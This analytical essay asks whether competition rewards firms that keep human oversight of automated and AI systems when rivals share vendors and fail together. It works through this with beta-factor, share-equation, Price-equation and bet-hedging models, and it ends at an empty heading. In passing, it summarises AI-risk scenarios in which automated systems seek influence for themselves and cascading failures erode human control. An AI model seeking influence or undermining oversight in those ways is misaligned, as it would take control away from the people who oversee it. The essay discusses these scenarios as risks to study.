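# Shared failures across competitors and why they can weaken selection for caution

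## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Companies increasingly let automated systems make decisions that employees used to make, such as which loans to approve, how much stock to order or which code to deploy. A *delegating firm* hands decisions to such systems with few human checks and no fallback if they break. A *cautious firm* uses them too, but pays for people to review the output, a manual fallback or a second supplier. These precautions cost money every year and help mainly when something goes wrong.

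Many people expect competition to determine which kind of firm does better. If delegating firms fail more often, their customers move to cautious rivals, and the careless firms lose market share. *Selection* is this change in market shares, which happens when some kinds of firm grow faster than others. It is appealing partly because no regulator has to know in advance which practices are dangerous.

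Selection favors caution only if failures hurt careless firms more than careful ones. Rivals often buy from the same software vendor, build on the same AI model or follow the same trade practice, so one fault can stop them all at once. This is a *common-mode failure*, or shared failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate firms or systems fail together. When every firm in a trade fails at the same time, customers have no better firm to switch to, and the careless firm may keep its place in the market.

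Whether a shared failure protects careless firms depends on which firms are *exposed*, meaning which firms the failure would harm, whether or not they were careless. If a fault stops every delegating firm and no cautious one, the cautious firms take the market, but if it stops both kinds, customers have no reason to switch.

### Why competition might reward caution

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) state the optimistic view clearly in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that market forces will be the main reason firms keep people in control of AI, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and leads the field on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, whose self-driving unit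 had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell the unit. Tesla has also been aggressive, and how that will affect the company is still unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause commercial success in this industry.

Four companies are a small sample, and the outcome was partly due to a regulator revoking Cruise's licence. The case is also unusually favourable to selection for caution, because each company ran its own driving software. Cruise's accidents didn't come from a fault its competitors shared, so Waymo's cars kept driving.

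Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect competition to reward safety in every industry. They list several, including garment making, meatpacking and steamboats, in which firms raced to the bottom on safety because the harm fell on other people, and in which regulation was the remedy. They also contrast transport with social media, where it is very hard to trace a harm back to a product. So even on the optimistic view, competition rewards caution only when people can tell who is responsible for a failure. Shared failures make that harder, because when one vendor's failure takes down ten firms, a customer cannot easily tell which of the ten had been careless.

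*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models some of this mathematically. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Accidents raise a firm's costs, and both the provider and the firm can pay for extra safety training that makes accidents rarer. A firm's profit rises as its own costs fall and as its rivals' costs rise, so a firm can gain on competitors by investing in safety. The firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The provider, however, may spend too little, because its fees do not cover the full value that its safety work creates.

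That asymmetry matters for shared failures because a firm's own training improves only its own system, while the provider's training improves every customer's. The incentive therefore looks weakest for the faults that all the customers share. The model covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and treats accidents as a steady running cost, so it cannot show what happens when one rare shock hits all the firms at the same time.

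### The argument in steps

The case against relying on competition runs as follows.

1. Selection acts on differences between rivals. A loss that takes the same proportion of every firm's business leaves market shares where they were. (Logical)
2. Rivals share suppliers, AI models and working practices. (Empirical)
3. A fault in something they share harms them together, the cautious along with the careless. (Empirical)
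4. Rescue and shared blame soften whatever harm remains. (Empirical)
5. So caution earns little, and firms that pay for it tend to lose ground to firms that do not. (Conclusion)

Only the statement about differences is true by arithmetic. If two equal firms each lose a fifth of their customers, each still has half of the remaining customers. The empirical premises are all matters of degree, and they could hold in one industry but not in another.

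The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that caution puts a firm at a disadvantage in years when nothing fails. If careful firms were also cheaper to run, they would win even without disasters. AI developers do seem to face this disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

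There is decent evidence that rivals share suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for direct access to language models, which businesses buy to use in their own software. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes how choices that are reasonable for each British financial firm add up to a dependency that no single firm can see or fix.

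It is less certain that companies sharing a supplier will be harmed together. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of AI insurance, most companies that build applications on AI models keep "hot backups", standby connections to a different provider, so one provider's failure would not disable them all. Many firms would then share a supplier but be only partly exposed to its failure.

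A backup model helps less if it makes the same mistake as the first. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies err together more than two weak models from the same company. If so, switching providers would get a firm through an outage but do much less about a bad judgement. The study leaves open whether the pattern holds outside finance.

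### Where the worry comes from in AI writing

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without a sudden seizure of power by machines, and that competition between firms is one of the causes. They expect that as AI systems come to make better and faster decisions about investment or supply chains, companies that keep strict human oversight will fall well behind those that cede control, perhaps until they cannot compete at all. They expect something similar among states. In their passage on competitive pressure, they do not weigh these gains against any losses from failed automation. Someone who trusts markets will reply that such losses discourage firms from ceding too much control, and the argument from shared failure is best read as an answer to that reply.

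Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes the same pressure in evolutionary terms. People check an AI system's output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save effort. Companies that keep the checks lose to those that drop them, a claim that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) later repeats. Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. In the paper, variation also protects against shared failure, as when farmers sow several kinds of seed so that no single disease destroys the whole field. In a *monoculture*, where many decision-makers use the same or very similar systems, firms are exposed to the same failures and differ too little for selection to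 act on. However, Hendrycks expects companies to create plenty of variety by adapting their AI systems to their own needs, so the paper lends little support to the premise that rivals fail together.

Joint failure is central to the second half of Christiano (2019), *What failure looks like*. In what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure", a few automated systems malfunction in response to some local shock during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. This enlarges the disturbance, so more systems meet conditions unlike those of their training and fail too. Christiano fears that society will eventually depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover. Some of the systems in the essay also seek influence for themselves, but the market argument does not depend on this. It does require that the market survive the failure, since cautious firms cannot gain customers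 from a collapse that nobody survives. Christiano also remarks that a society that is good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as a warning.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios contain feedback that reinforces the risk but none that restrains it. Jedlička is thinking mostly of social forces, such as political conflict and public resistance. Bankruptcies among reckless firms would also restrain the risk, and an economist would probably name them first.

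### Common-mode failure and the beta factor

Safety engineers, led by the nuclear industry, have worked on shared failure for about half a century. A plant has two pumps where one would do, so that either can break without harm. The second pump adds little protection if the same cause breaks both.

In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic fault. The coupling factor is whatever the units have in common that lets the fault reach all of them, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or procedures. For companies, a defective update would be a root cause and the vendor they share a coupling factor. Engineers disagree about definitions, and some treat "common-mode" as a narrower term than "common-cause". The fullest definition on the slides, from Smith and Watson in 1980, also excludes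 cascades, in which one unit's failure brings down the next. By this definition, Christiano's scenario is largely a cascade, whereas an outage at a vendor that stops all its customers at once is a common-cause failure.

The simplest way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Let *p* be the probability that a unit fails in a given period, and let *b* (engineers write β) be the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause. The shared failure then has probability *bp*. Each unit also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − *b*)*p*, and two such failures coincide with that probability squared. So, leaving aside a tiny overlap between the two routes:

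P(both fail) = *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

If *p* = 5% and *b* = 20%, the shared part of each unit's failure probability is 1% and the unit's own part is 4%. The probability that both units fail is then 1% plus 4% squared, or 1.16%. That is more than four times the 0.25% (5% squared) it would be if the failures were independent.

Adding units barely helps. With a third identical unit, the chance that all three fail is about 1.01%, against roughly 0.01% under independence, because the 1% from the shared cause stays put however many copies there are. To bring it down, an engineer has to make the root cause rarer or the units less alike. (A *b* of 20% is on the high side for hardware. One international standard's checklist gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, while an older checklist goes up to 30% in the worst case.)

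The model is only a starting point for companies. According to a risk handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, it covers only single failures and failures of the entire group. The regulator's own plant models use a more detailed method that gives separate probabilities to exactly two units failing, exactly three, and so on. Partial failures matter a great deal for companies, because a vendor fault that stops six out of ten rivals can shift customers to the other four, while a fault that stops all ten cannot. The standard models also assume that all units in a group are equally reliable, but the dispute is about whether cautious firms are more reliable than delegating ones.

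The NRC handbook also describes a case that may be relevant to anyone with two suppliers. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, pumps driven by electric motors and pumps driven by steam turbines failed together because the packing inside both types gave way.

### Idiosyncratic and aggregate risk

Economists make much the same distinction between *idiosyncratic risk*, which affects firms independently of one another, and *aggregate risk*, which affects all exposed firms at the same time. One retailer mishandling a move to new software is an example of the first. An outage at a payment processor is an example of the second for the retailers that use it.

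An industry's average failure rate does not show whether its risk is idiosyncratic or aggregate. Suppose each of a hundred delegating firms has a 5% chance of failing in any year. If the risk is purely idiosyncratic, about five fail in a typical year, so customers, insurers and managers regularly see failures. If it is purely aggregate, all hundred fail together about one year in twenty and none fail in the other years. The second industry looks safe most of the time, and Hendrycks expects companies to drop their checks during these quiet years.

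Suppose the second industry also has some cautious firms. If they have a fallback that works without the common supplier, they gain the customers of a hundred stopped rivals in the bad year. Such a shock can favour caution even more than scattered failures would, because growth compounds and one very bad year lowers a firm's long-run growth rate. But if their caution consists of human reviewers who check the output of the same supplier's system and cannot do its job when it stops, the cautious firms stop too, and they gain no customers from having paid the reviewers through all the quiet years.

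## Why selection responds only to differences between rivals

Competition can correct a careless firm in three ways. The firm can go bankrupt, its customers can leave for a rival, or its managers can copy a firm that is doing better. All three depend on a difference between firms that shows up in their results, and a failure that hits every firm alike produces no such difference.

### Bankruptcy, lost customers and imitation

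Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gave the classic account of how a market selects among firms. Alchian objected to economists' usual assumption that firms maximise profit, because managers facing an uncertain future cannot know which action will do that. Alchian argued that the market sorts firms anyway, because those that make a profit survive, whether through skill or luck, and those that make losses disappear. Alchian's illustration is a crowd of travellers who choose roads out of Chicago at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving.

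To make a profit, a firm only has to be better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race, in which the award goes to the fastest "even if all the competitors loaf." Selection therefore favors cautious firms only if they are safer than their rivals in a way that affects profits, whether or not they are safe by an absolute standard.

Bankruptcy corrects carelessness when careless firms lose the most money. In a shared failure, every firm may make a loss in the same year, so profit no longer distinguishes careful firms from careless ones. Survival then depends on something else, such as cash reserves or patient lenders. A cautious firm that spent its spare cash on a fallback that didn't work could be the first to fail.

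A bankruptcy does not always help the firms that remain. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found that a bankruptcy announcement lowers the share value of the firm's competitors by 1% on average. The drop is larger in industries where the bankrupt firm's shares and its rivals' shares usually move together. Investors seem to treat the bankruptcy mainly as bad news about the whole industry. Lenders also charge companies more around the time of a rival's bankruptcy, according to *Industry contagion in loan spreads*, though the effect is milder in industries dominated by a few large firms, where survivors can pick up market share.

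Customers who want to leave a careless firm need a better firm to go to and some way of recognising it. Recognising it is hard because most precautions are invisible from outside. According to Scientific American, Cruise had no chief safety officer and no effective safety management system, unlike the other leading robotaxi companies. Passengers could see the price and whether a car turned up, but they could hardly have known about this difference when they booked a ride.

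Imitation has the same weakness. Alchian thought that managers copy whatever successful firms appear to have in common, for lack of a better guide, and that many business conventions began this way. Following a convention also spares managers from independent decisions that would look inexcusable if they went wrong. But copying spreads caution only if cautious firms visibly do better. If a shared failure has a 5% chance of happening each year, a delegating firm has a 60% chance of going ten years without one, and throughout that time it may look like the firm to copy. Alchian likewise thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to "venturesome and lucky" people instead of careful ones.

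Managers can also learn by trial and error, but Alchian points out that a trial teaches them something only if they can compare its result with the result of doing otherwise. They can't make that comparison when conditions change for everyone. A manager whose firm stopped along with all its rivals is in much the same position, because no competitor kept running to show what a working fallback would have been worth.

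### The share equation

A firm's *growth factor* is the number that multiplies its business in a year, so 1.10 means growth of 10%. Its market share then changes as follows:

new share = old share × own growth factor ÷ average growth factor of the market

The average weights each firm by its share. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes the same equation for biology as *q′* = *q* × *w*/*w̄*, where *q* is how common a type is, *w* is its fitness and *w̄* is the average fitness. Economists also use equations of this family for competing firms, as Metcalfe (1994) does in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*.

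A firm that grows at the average rate keeps its share, however well or badly the market as a whole is doing. Now suppose a failure destroys 60% of every firm's business at the end of the year. Each growth factor shrinks to 0.40 of what it was, and so does the average:

*q* × (0.40 × *w*) ÷ (0.40 × *w̄*) = *q* × *w*/*w̄*

The two 0.40s cancel, so each firm ends the year with the same share it would have had without the failure. This holds only when losses are proportional to size. A flat loss for every firm would hurt small firms more than large ones.

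### Three failures in a market with two kinds of firm

Suppose delegating firms and cautious firms each have half of a market. In an ordinary year, delegating firms grow by 10% and cautious firms by 6%, because precautions cost money. Each year there is a 5% chance of a failure, in which case an exposed firm ends the year with 40% of the business it had at the start. These invented numbers make it possible to compare different kinds of failure.

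| What happens in the year | Delegating firms' average growth factor | Cautious firms' average growth factor | Cautious share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 1.10 | 1.06 | 49.1% |
| 5% of delegating firms fail independently | 1.065 | 1.06 | 49.9% |
| One failure hits all delegating firms | 0.40 | 1.06 | 72.6% |
| One failure hits every firm | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50.0% |

When failures are independent, 95% of the delegating firms grow by a factor of 1.10 and 5% shrink to 0.40 of their size, for an average factor of 1.065. That is slightly higher than the cautious firms' 1.06, so the cautious firms shrink slightly relative to their rivals, even though some of those rivals fail every year. Delegating firms would lose this advantage if the failure rate rose above about 5.7%.

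If a failure hits all the delegating firms and none of the cautious ones, the cautious share rises to 1.06 ÷ (1.06 + 0.40), or 72.6%. This happens only about one year in twenty. In the other years the cautious firms lose a little share, though compounding can still put them ahead in the long run.

If the failure hits every firm, the cautious firms still have half of a much smaller market. They avoid the usual 0.9-point loss of share only because the example assumes that the failure wipes out the year's growth, including the delegating firms' advantage. If the 60% loss came on top of normal growth, the cautious share would be 49.1%, the same as in a year with no failure.

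So the argument against relying on competition requires more than careless firms failing together. Either the cautious firms must be exposed too, or somebody must compensate the delegating firms for their losses, for example through a rescue.

Cautious firms gain share in the year of a failure unless all of them are exposed to it. If the failure hits every delegating firm and half the cautious ones, the cautious share still rises to 64.6%. If it hits nine in ten cautious firms, the share rises to 53.8%. However, a small gain may not make up for many years of slower growth. Compensation also reduces the gain by degrees. If a rescue lifted the delegating firms from 0.40 to 0.80 of their former business, the cautious share would be 57.0%, compared with 72.6% without the rescue.

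The effect of a payoff difference also depends on how common each kind of firm already is. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) models two competing kinds of trading behaviour with a continuous version of the share equation, in which a share *x* changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*) times the difference in payoffs. The product *x*(1 − *x*) is largest when the two kinds are equally common and close to zero when one is rare. If cautious firms have shrunk to 5% of the market, a failure that hits every delegating firm and no cautious one raises the cautious share to only 12.2%.

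Recovery from a shared failure can also create differences between rivals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competing lineages of AI systems. Members of a lineage can fail together because they share the same technology. Some systems spend resources on helping people, while others spend everything on copying themselves. If every lineage benefits from that help, helping brings no competitive advantage. But it can become an advantage if people restore the helpful systems first after a shared failure. For that to happen, people must be able to tell which systems were helpful, and the systems must not be able to restore themselves easily.

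A market could work in the same way. Suppose a failure stops every firm, but customers and lenders return to the cautious ones sooner, and cautious firms end the year with 0.60 of their former business and delegating firms with 0.40. The cautious firms' share of the market then rises from 50% to 60%. But customers would have to know which firms had been cautious, and they could learn little about that from a failure that stopped every firm.

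### The Price equation

The example treats caution as something a firm either has or lacks, but many precautions come in degrees. For example, an employee may check a larger or smaller proportion of automated decisions. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in the 1970s, covers these cases too.

Let *z* be the amount of the precaution at a firm, *q* the firm's market share and *w* its growth factor. By the share equation, the firm's share changes by *q*(*w*/*w̄* − 1). Multiplying each firm's change by its *z* and adding up over all firms gives the change in the market's average level of precaution:

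change in average *z* = Σ *q*(*w*/*w̄* − 1)*z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄*

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if firms that take more precautions grow faster and negative if they grow more slowly. It is zero if all firms grow at the same rate, however much their precautions differ. A loss that takes the same proportion from every firm shrinks the covariance and the average growth factor by that proportion, so it cancels here too.

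The formula gives the same answers as before. Let *z* be 1 for a cautious firm and 0 for a delegating one, so the average of *z* is the cautious share. When a failure hits only the delegating firms, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.06 − 0.40) = 0.165, and the average growth factor is 0.73. Dividing the covariance by the average growth factor gives 0.226, so the cautious share rises from 50% to 72.6%.

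This is only the part of the change that comes from selection. The full equation has a second term for changes within firms, which covers imitation and also learning from an accident investigation, which doesn't require any firm to have done better than another. If a failure stops every firm and a fifth of the delegating firms then buy a fallback, the cautious share rises from 50% to 60% although no customer has switched. Shared failure can therefore stop selection without stopping firms from learning, and people who want to rely on competition could reasonably point to that. However, managers might stop paying for the fallback if a decade passed without another failure.

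Frank discusses critics who dismiss the Price equation as a tautology, like the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank accepts that the equation is a mathematical identity but finds it useful for separating selection from everything else. The critics have a point when the question is whether markets reward caution, because the equation is true whatever firms do. Only evidence can show whether careful firms grow faster.

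*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which whether accuracy rose or fell depended on what mistakes cost. Twenty AI agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They all used the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to each agent. Every answer earned money, and the researchers replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of the most profitable ones. In one market, a wrong answer brought a heavy fine, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, a wrong answer cost nothing, but agents paid for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that worked through the sums wrote more and so paid more. When the researchers removed agents at random as a check, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, a change that was not statistically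 significant over ten runs.

The market with no fines resembles an industry where shared failures hide the cost of carelessness. Care costs money in every round, and careless agents pay no more for their mistakes than careful ones do. Nobody told the agents how the market worked, so the decline in care did not require any of them to cut corners on purpose. The decline also reduced variety among the agents. In eight of the ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder. If the same thing happens among firms, selection will have fewer differences to act on when a failure comes. The experiment did not include a shock to all the agents at once, so it only partly supports the argument.

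### Selection between industries and countries

Even if every firm in an industry fails, customers may turn to something outside it. Travellers can take a train when the airlines stop, and shoppers can order from abroad. An industry can therefore lose customers through a failure that changes nothing inside it. The share equation applies to whole industries as well as to firms, and *Levels of structural change* (2020), an analysis of China's development push from 1998 to 2014, applies it to both. Frank shows that the Price equation also splits into selection between groups and selection within them.

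Whether this favours caution depends on how cautious the outsiders are. Suppose the domestic industry has 90% of a market, is half cautious and half delegating, and relies on one supplier. Foreign firms have the other 10% and use a different supplier. A failure at the domestic supplier then cuts every domestic firm to 40% of its previous business. If the foreign firms are all cautious and grow by 6%, their share rises to 22.7%, and the cautious share of the whole market rises from 55% to 61.4%. If the foreign firms are all delegating and grow by 10%, their share rises to 23.4%, and the cautious share falls from 45% to 38.3%. In both cases the foreign firms gain because they had a different supplier, though they may have been no more careful than anyone else.

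Foreign competition can make firms less careful. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give the example of Ford, which planned to produce a new model in only 25 months as imported cars gained market share in the 1960s. The Ford Pinto reached customers ahead of schedule, with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. A jury later found Ford liable for deaths and injuries.

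There seems to be little evidence on how quickly industries or countries lose their market position after failing as a whole. It probably depends on how long the failure lasts compared with how long customers need to switch. Online shoppers can switch within minutes, so a country's retailers could lose sales to foreign sites during a one-day outage, though many customers would return the next day. A manufacturer that has designed its products around domestic parts might need a year to change suppliers, so switching because of a week's disruption would hardly be worthwhile.

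The outside rival also has to be big enough. If it starts with 1% of the market, the same failure raises its share only to about 2.6%, assuming it can serve the extra customers. Selection between countries is likely to be slower still, because few people or companies emigrate after one bad year and there are not many countries to select among.

In some cases there is no outside rival. A foreign company cannot take over a hospital's patients or a city's electricity supply at short notice. In other industries, foreign rivals exist but may depend on the same supplier, since three companies sell most of the direct access to language models. If a failure reached the whole world economy, as Christiano's correlated automation failure might, no other economy would be left to gain from it. There would be only one group to select from, so the covariance between groups would be zero.

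## When a shared shock favours caution more strongly

A failure that stops every delegating firm but no cautious one can favour caution more strongly than scattered failures do, even if each firm fails equally often in both cases. The reasoning comes from evolutionary biology, where the shared shock is a drought rather than a vendor failure, and it depends on the difference between two kinds of average.

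### Arithmetic and geometric growth

In the running example, a delegating firm has a growth factor of 1.10 in an ordinary year and 0.40 in a year when it fails, which has a 5% chance of happening. If such firms fail independently, the group as a whole grows each year by the *arithmetic mean*, the ordinary average:

0.95 × 1.10 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 1.065

If one failure hits them all, the whole group has either a good year or a terrible one. After *T* years with *B* failures, its business is 1.10^(*T* − *B*) × 0.40^*B* times what it was at the start. Over a long period *B* comes close to 5% of *T*, so yearly growth comes close to the *geometric mean*:

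1.10^0.95 × 0.40^0.05 ≈ 1.046

Cautious firms that escape the failure grow by a factor of 1.06 every year. They lose to delegating firms when those firms fail independently, but beat them when they fail together. Each delegating firm faces the same odds in both cases, so the correlation alone changes which type of firm wins.

The geometric mean is lower because big losses are hard to make up. A firm that loses 60% of its business has to grow by 150% to recover. When failures are independent, growth at the other delegating firms offsets the group's losses in the same year, but in a shared failure no delegating firm is growing.

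Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, give the same derivation for animals that have a random number of offspring. Economists took an interest because it might explain people's attitudes to risk. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, concluded that natural selection favours individuals who dislike shared risk more than independent risk. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *The origin of risk aversion*, found that in a simple model with two possible choices, selection produces aversion to shared risk and indifference to independent risk. Selection can favour an independent risk over a shared one even when the independent risk has a higher chance of failure. In the running example, delegating firms have a growth factor of 1.051 with an independent failure risk of 7% a year,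 compared with 1.046 with a shared risk of 5%.

Some shared risks carry no such penalty. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes model a population that grows continuously, and treat changes in birth and death rates separately from disasters that cut the population at once. Robson and Samuelson explain that shared swings in the growth rate don't reduce long-run growth in a simple model of this kind. A population that grows at a continuous rate of 2% one year and 6% the next reaches the same size as it would after two years at 4%.

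Sudden losses do more long-run damage when they hit all the delegating firms at once. If 5% of the firms lose 60% of their business each year, the group loses 3% a year. If all of them lose 60% once every twenty years, the group's long-run loss is equivalent to about 4.5% a year. The argument that shared shocks favour caution more strongly therefore applies well to a failure that suddenly wipes out much of the firms' business, and less well to a fault that slows their growth for a while.

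### Seeds, dry years and bet-hedging

An annual plant lives for one season, so if all its seeds sprout in a year without enough rain, its line dies out. Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, modelled a plant whose seeds either germinate or stay dormant in the soil. Seeds that germinate yield new seeds in numbers that depend on conditions, while some of the dormant seeds decay. Cohen derived the fraction that should germinate to maximise long-run growth.

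In an example with invented numbers, a germinating seed yields three seeds in nine years out of ten and none in the tenth, and 80% of dormant seeds survive each year. If a fraction *g* germinates, the number of seeds changes by a factor of 3*g* + 0.8(1 − *g*) in a good year and 0.8(1 − *g*) in a bad one. The arithmetic mean is highest, at 2.7, when every seed germinates, but then the first bad year kills the line. The geometric mean, which measures long-run growth, is highest when about 86% germinate. Keeping the other 14% in the soil lowers the arithmetic mean to 2.44 but raises the geometric mean from 0 to 1.96.

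This is *bet-hedging*, accepting lower average growth in return for smaller swings. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, illustrate it with an example from Seger and Brockmann (1987). Four types of plant compete, and wet and dry years are equally likely. The numbers are relative, so only comparisons between types matter.

| Type of plant | Success in a dry year | Success in a wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
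|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1.000 | 0.580 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixed type (44% of its plants dry-year specialists, the rest wet-year) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean of the four types, yet it replaces either specialist in the long run. A cautious firm with a working fallback is in a similar position. The mixed type does better than the generalist, even though each of its plants is a specialist, because some of them suit the weather each year.

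Starrfelt and Kokko put both routes into one approximate formula:

long-run growth ≈ *μ* − *ρσ*² ÷ 2*μ*

Here *μ* is the average growth factor, *σ*² is the variance in a single member's growth, and *ρ* is the correlation between members of the same type. The generalist lowers *σ*², while the mixed type mostly lowers *ρ*. (The formula assumes small swings. For the delegating firms it gives 1.054 when failures are shared, compared with the exact 1.046.)

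The mixed type does not reliably reward caution, because delegating firms can lower their correlation without becoming more careful. Suppose they spread evenly over several vendors, each with its own 5% chance of failing, and spread out evenly again after every failure. With two vendors, their long-run growth factor is 1.058, just below that of the cautious firms. With three, it is 1.061, which puts them ahead again. When a vendor fails, firms benefit from having a different vendor, whether or not anyone checks the output.

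### Evidence from bacteria and desert plants

Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, watched the strategy evolve in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They took twelve lines through 16 rounds of growth that alternated between still and shaken broth. At the end of each round they discarded whatever type was common and started the next round from a single colony that looked different. Most lines survived by producing a new mutant each time. But in two of the twelve, a type evolved that switched at random between two forms, so it always had some members that the researchers wouldn't discard. It lasted for the remaining seven rounds. None of the control lines, which the researchers selected for an unchanging appearance, evolved switching.

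To check that switching kept the type alive, the researchers put one of the switchers through the same regime but ignored the variants it produced by switching, and it died out every time.

The experiment is good evidence that repeated shocks to a whole population can produce bet-hedging. But each round began from one colony, so the switchers did not have to compete with the type they had replaced. Beaumont and colleagues point out that faster-growing, non-switching types would have eliminated the switchers without this bottleneck. Cautious firms have no such protection in markets, where they face faster-growing rivals in every quiet year.

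*Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging* (Libby and Ratcliff, 2019) describes how desert annuals also hedge. Spring rain in the desert varies from year to year in ways that are hard or impossible to predict, and these plants have evolved to delay germination in some of their seeds. They have had a very long time to adjust to drought, while companies have used AI systems for a few years and may not yet have experienced the failure that matters most.

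### The running example over a century

Suppose a failure happens exactly every 20 years, and it hits all the delegating firms and none of the cautious ones. Each group starts with half the market.

| Year of the failure | Cautious share just before | Cautious share just after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.1% | 56.7% |
| 40 | 39.3% | 63.2% |
| 60 | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| 80 | 52.7% | 74.7% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 79.5% |

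The cautious firms lose market share for 19 years at a time and then regain more than they lost. After a century they have almost 80% of the market. If the delegating firms had failed just as often but independently, the cautious firms' share would have fallen to 38.4%. People who trust competition can fairly say that common-mode failure supports their view in this case.

Starrfelt and Kokko give a reason why such a shock can strongly favour caution even in a market full of careless firms, which is that variance hurts a common type more than a rare one. A type that already has most of the market has little left to gain in a good year and a lot to lose in a bad one. When cautious firms have 5% of the market, they lose 0.17 percentage points of share in an ordinary year and gain 7.2 when there is a failure, about 42 times as much. When they have 90%, their gain from a failure is only about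 18 times their loss in an ordinary year.

But cautious firms can win in the long run and still be a minority when the shock comes. In the table, year 80 is the first time they hold a majority just before a failure. The first failure stops firms that hold two-thirds of the market, and the cautious firms' larger share in year 100 does little for customers who need the service that day.

Real failures also happen at irregular intervals. If the chance of a failure is 5% each year, there is a 36% chance of none in the first 20 years. The cautious firms need at least four failures in a century to come out ahead, so there is a 26% chance that the delegating firms are still ahead after 100 years.

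### How often the failure has to come

An ordinary year shrinks the cautious firms, relative to the delegating ones, by a factor of 1.06 ÷ 1.10. A shared failure that spares them multiplies their relative size by 1.06 ÷ 0.40, or 2.65. They gain overall if the number of ordinary years per failure, *n*, satisfies

*n* × ln(1.10 ÷ 1.06) < ln(1.06 ÷ 0.40)

which works out at *n* < 26.3. In other words, caution wins only if there are fewer than about 26 ordinary years per failure, which means a failure risk above about 3.7% a year. With independent failures, the risk would have to be above about 5.7%. So correlation changes the winner only if the risk lies between those two figures. Delegating firms win in either case if failures are rarer, and lose in either case if they are more frequent.

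The limit of 26 years depends heavily on the invented numbers. It would fall to about eight years if delegation let firms grow by 20% in ordinary years instead of 10%, or if the failure, perhaps softened by a rescue, left the delegating firms with 80% of their business instead of 40%. An outage that left delegating firms only 2% smaller at the end of the year would have to happen about every third year for cautious firms to come out ahead. A failure that destroyed 90% of the delegating firms' business could be as rare as once in about 65 years, and if it destroyed everything, cautious firms would come out ahead however rare it was, provided some were still there. The argument from evolution is therefore much stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary outages.

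If a delegating firm's total risk stays at 5%, it falls behind cautious firms once a little over a quarter of its failures are shared. Let *b*, as in the beta-factor model, be the shared fraction of its failures. At *b* = 20%, the delegating firms' long-run growth factor is 1.061, barely ahead of the cautious firms'. At 30%, it is 1.059, and they fall behind.

The cautious firms' precautions also have to work. A shared failure that cuts them to the same 0.40 as their rivals gives them no advantage, and their caution still holds them back in every ordinary year. When shared failures happen once every twenty years on average, the cautious firms come out ahead only if they escape more than about 72% of the failures that hit their rivals. A firm whose fallback works half the time is therefore safer than its rivals but still loses to them.

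In an industry with only a few firms, even independent failures do not average out. Shpak's *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number* discusses a formula that Gillespie published in 1974, in which a type's effective fitness is its average minus the ratio of its variance to the population size. A risky type with a higher average therefore does better in a large population than in a small one. Applied roughly to the running example with independent failures, the formula favours delegating firms in a market of five or more firms and cautious firms in a smaller one. So selection might favour caution among three big cloud sellers even without shared failures, though the formula is for organisms that reproduce, and the difference in a market this small would be hard to tell from luck.

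### Whether cautious firms last until the shock

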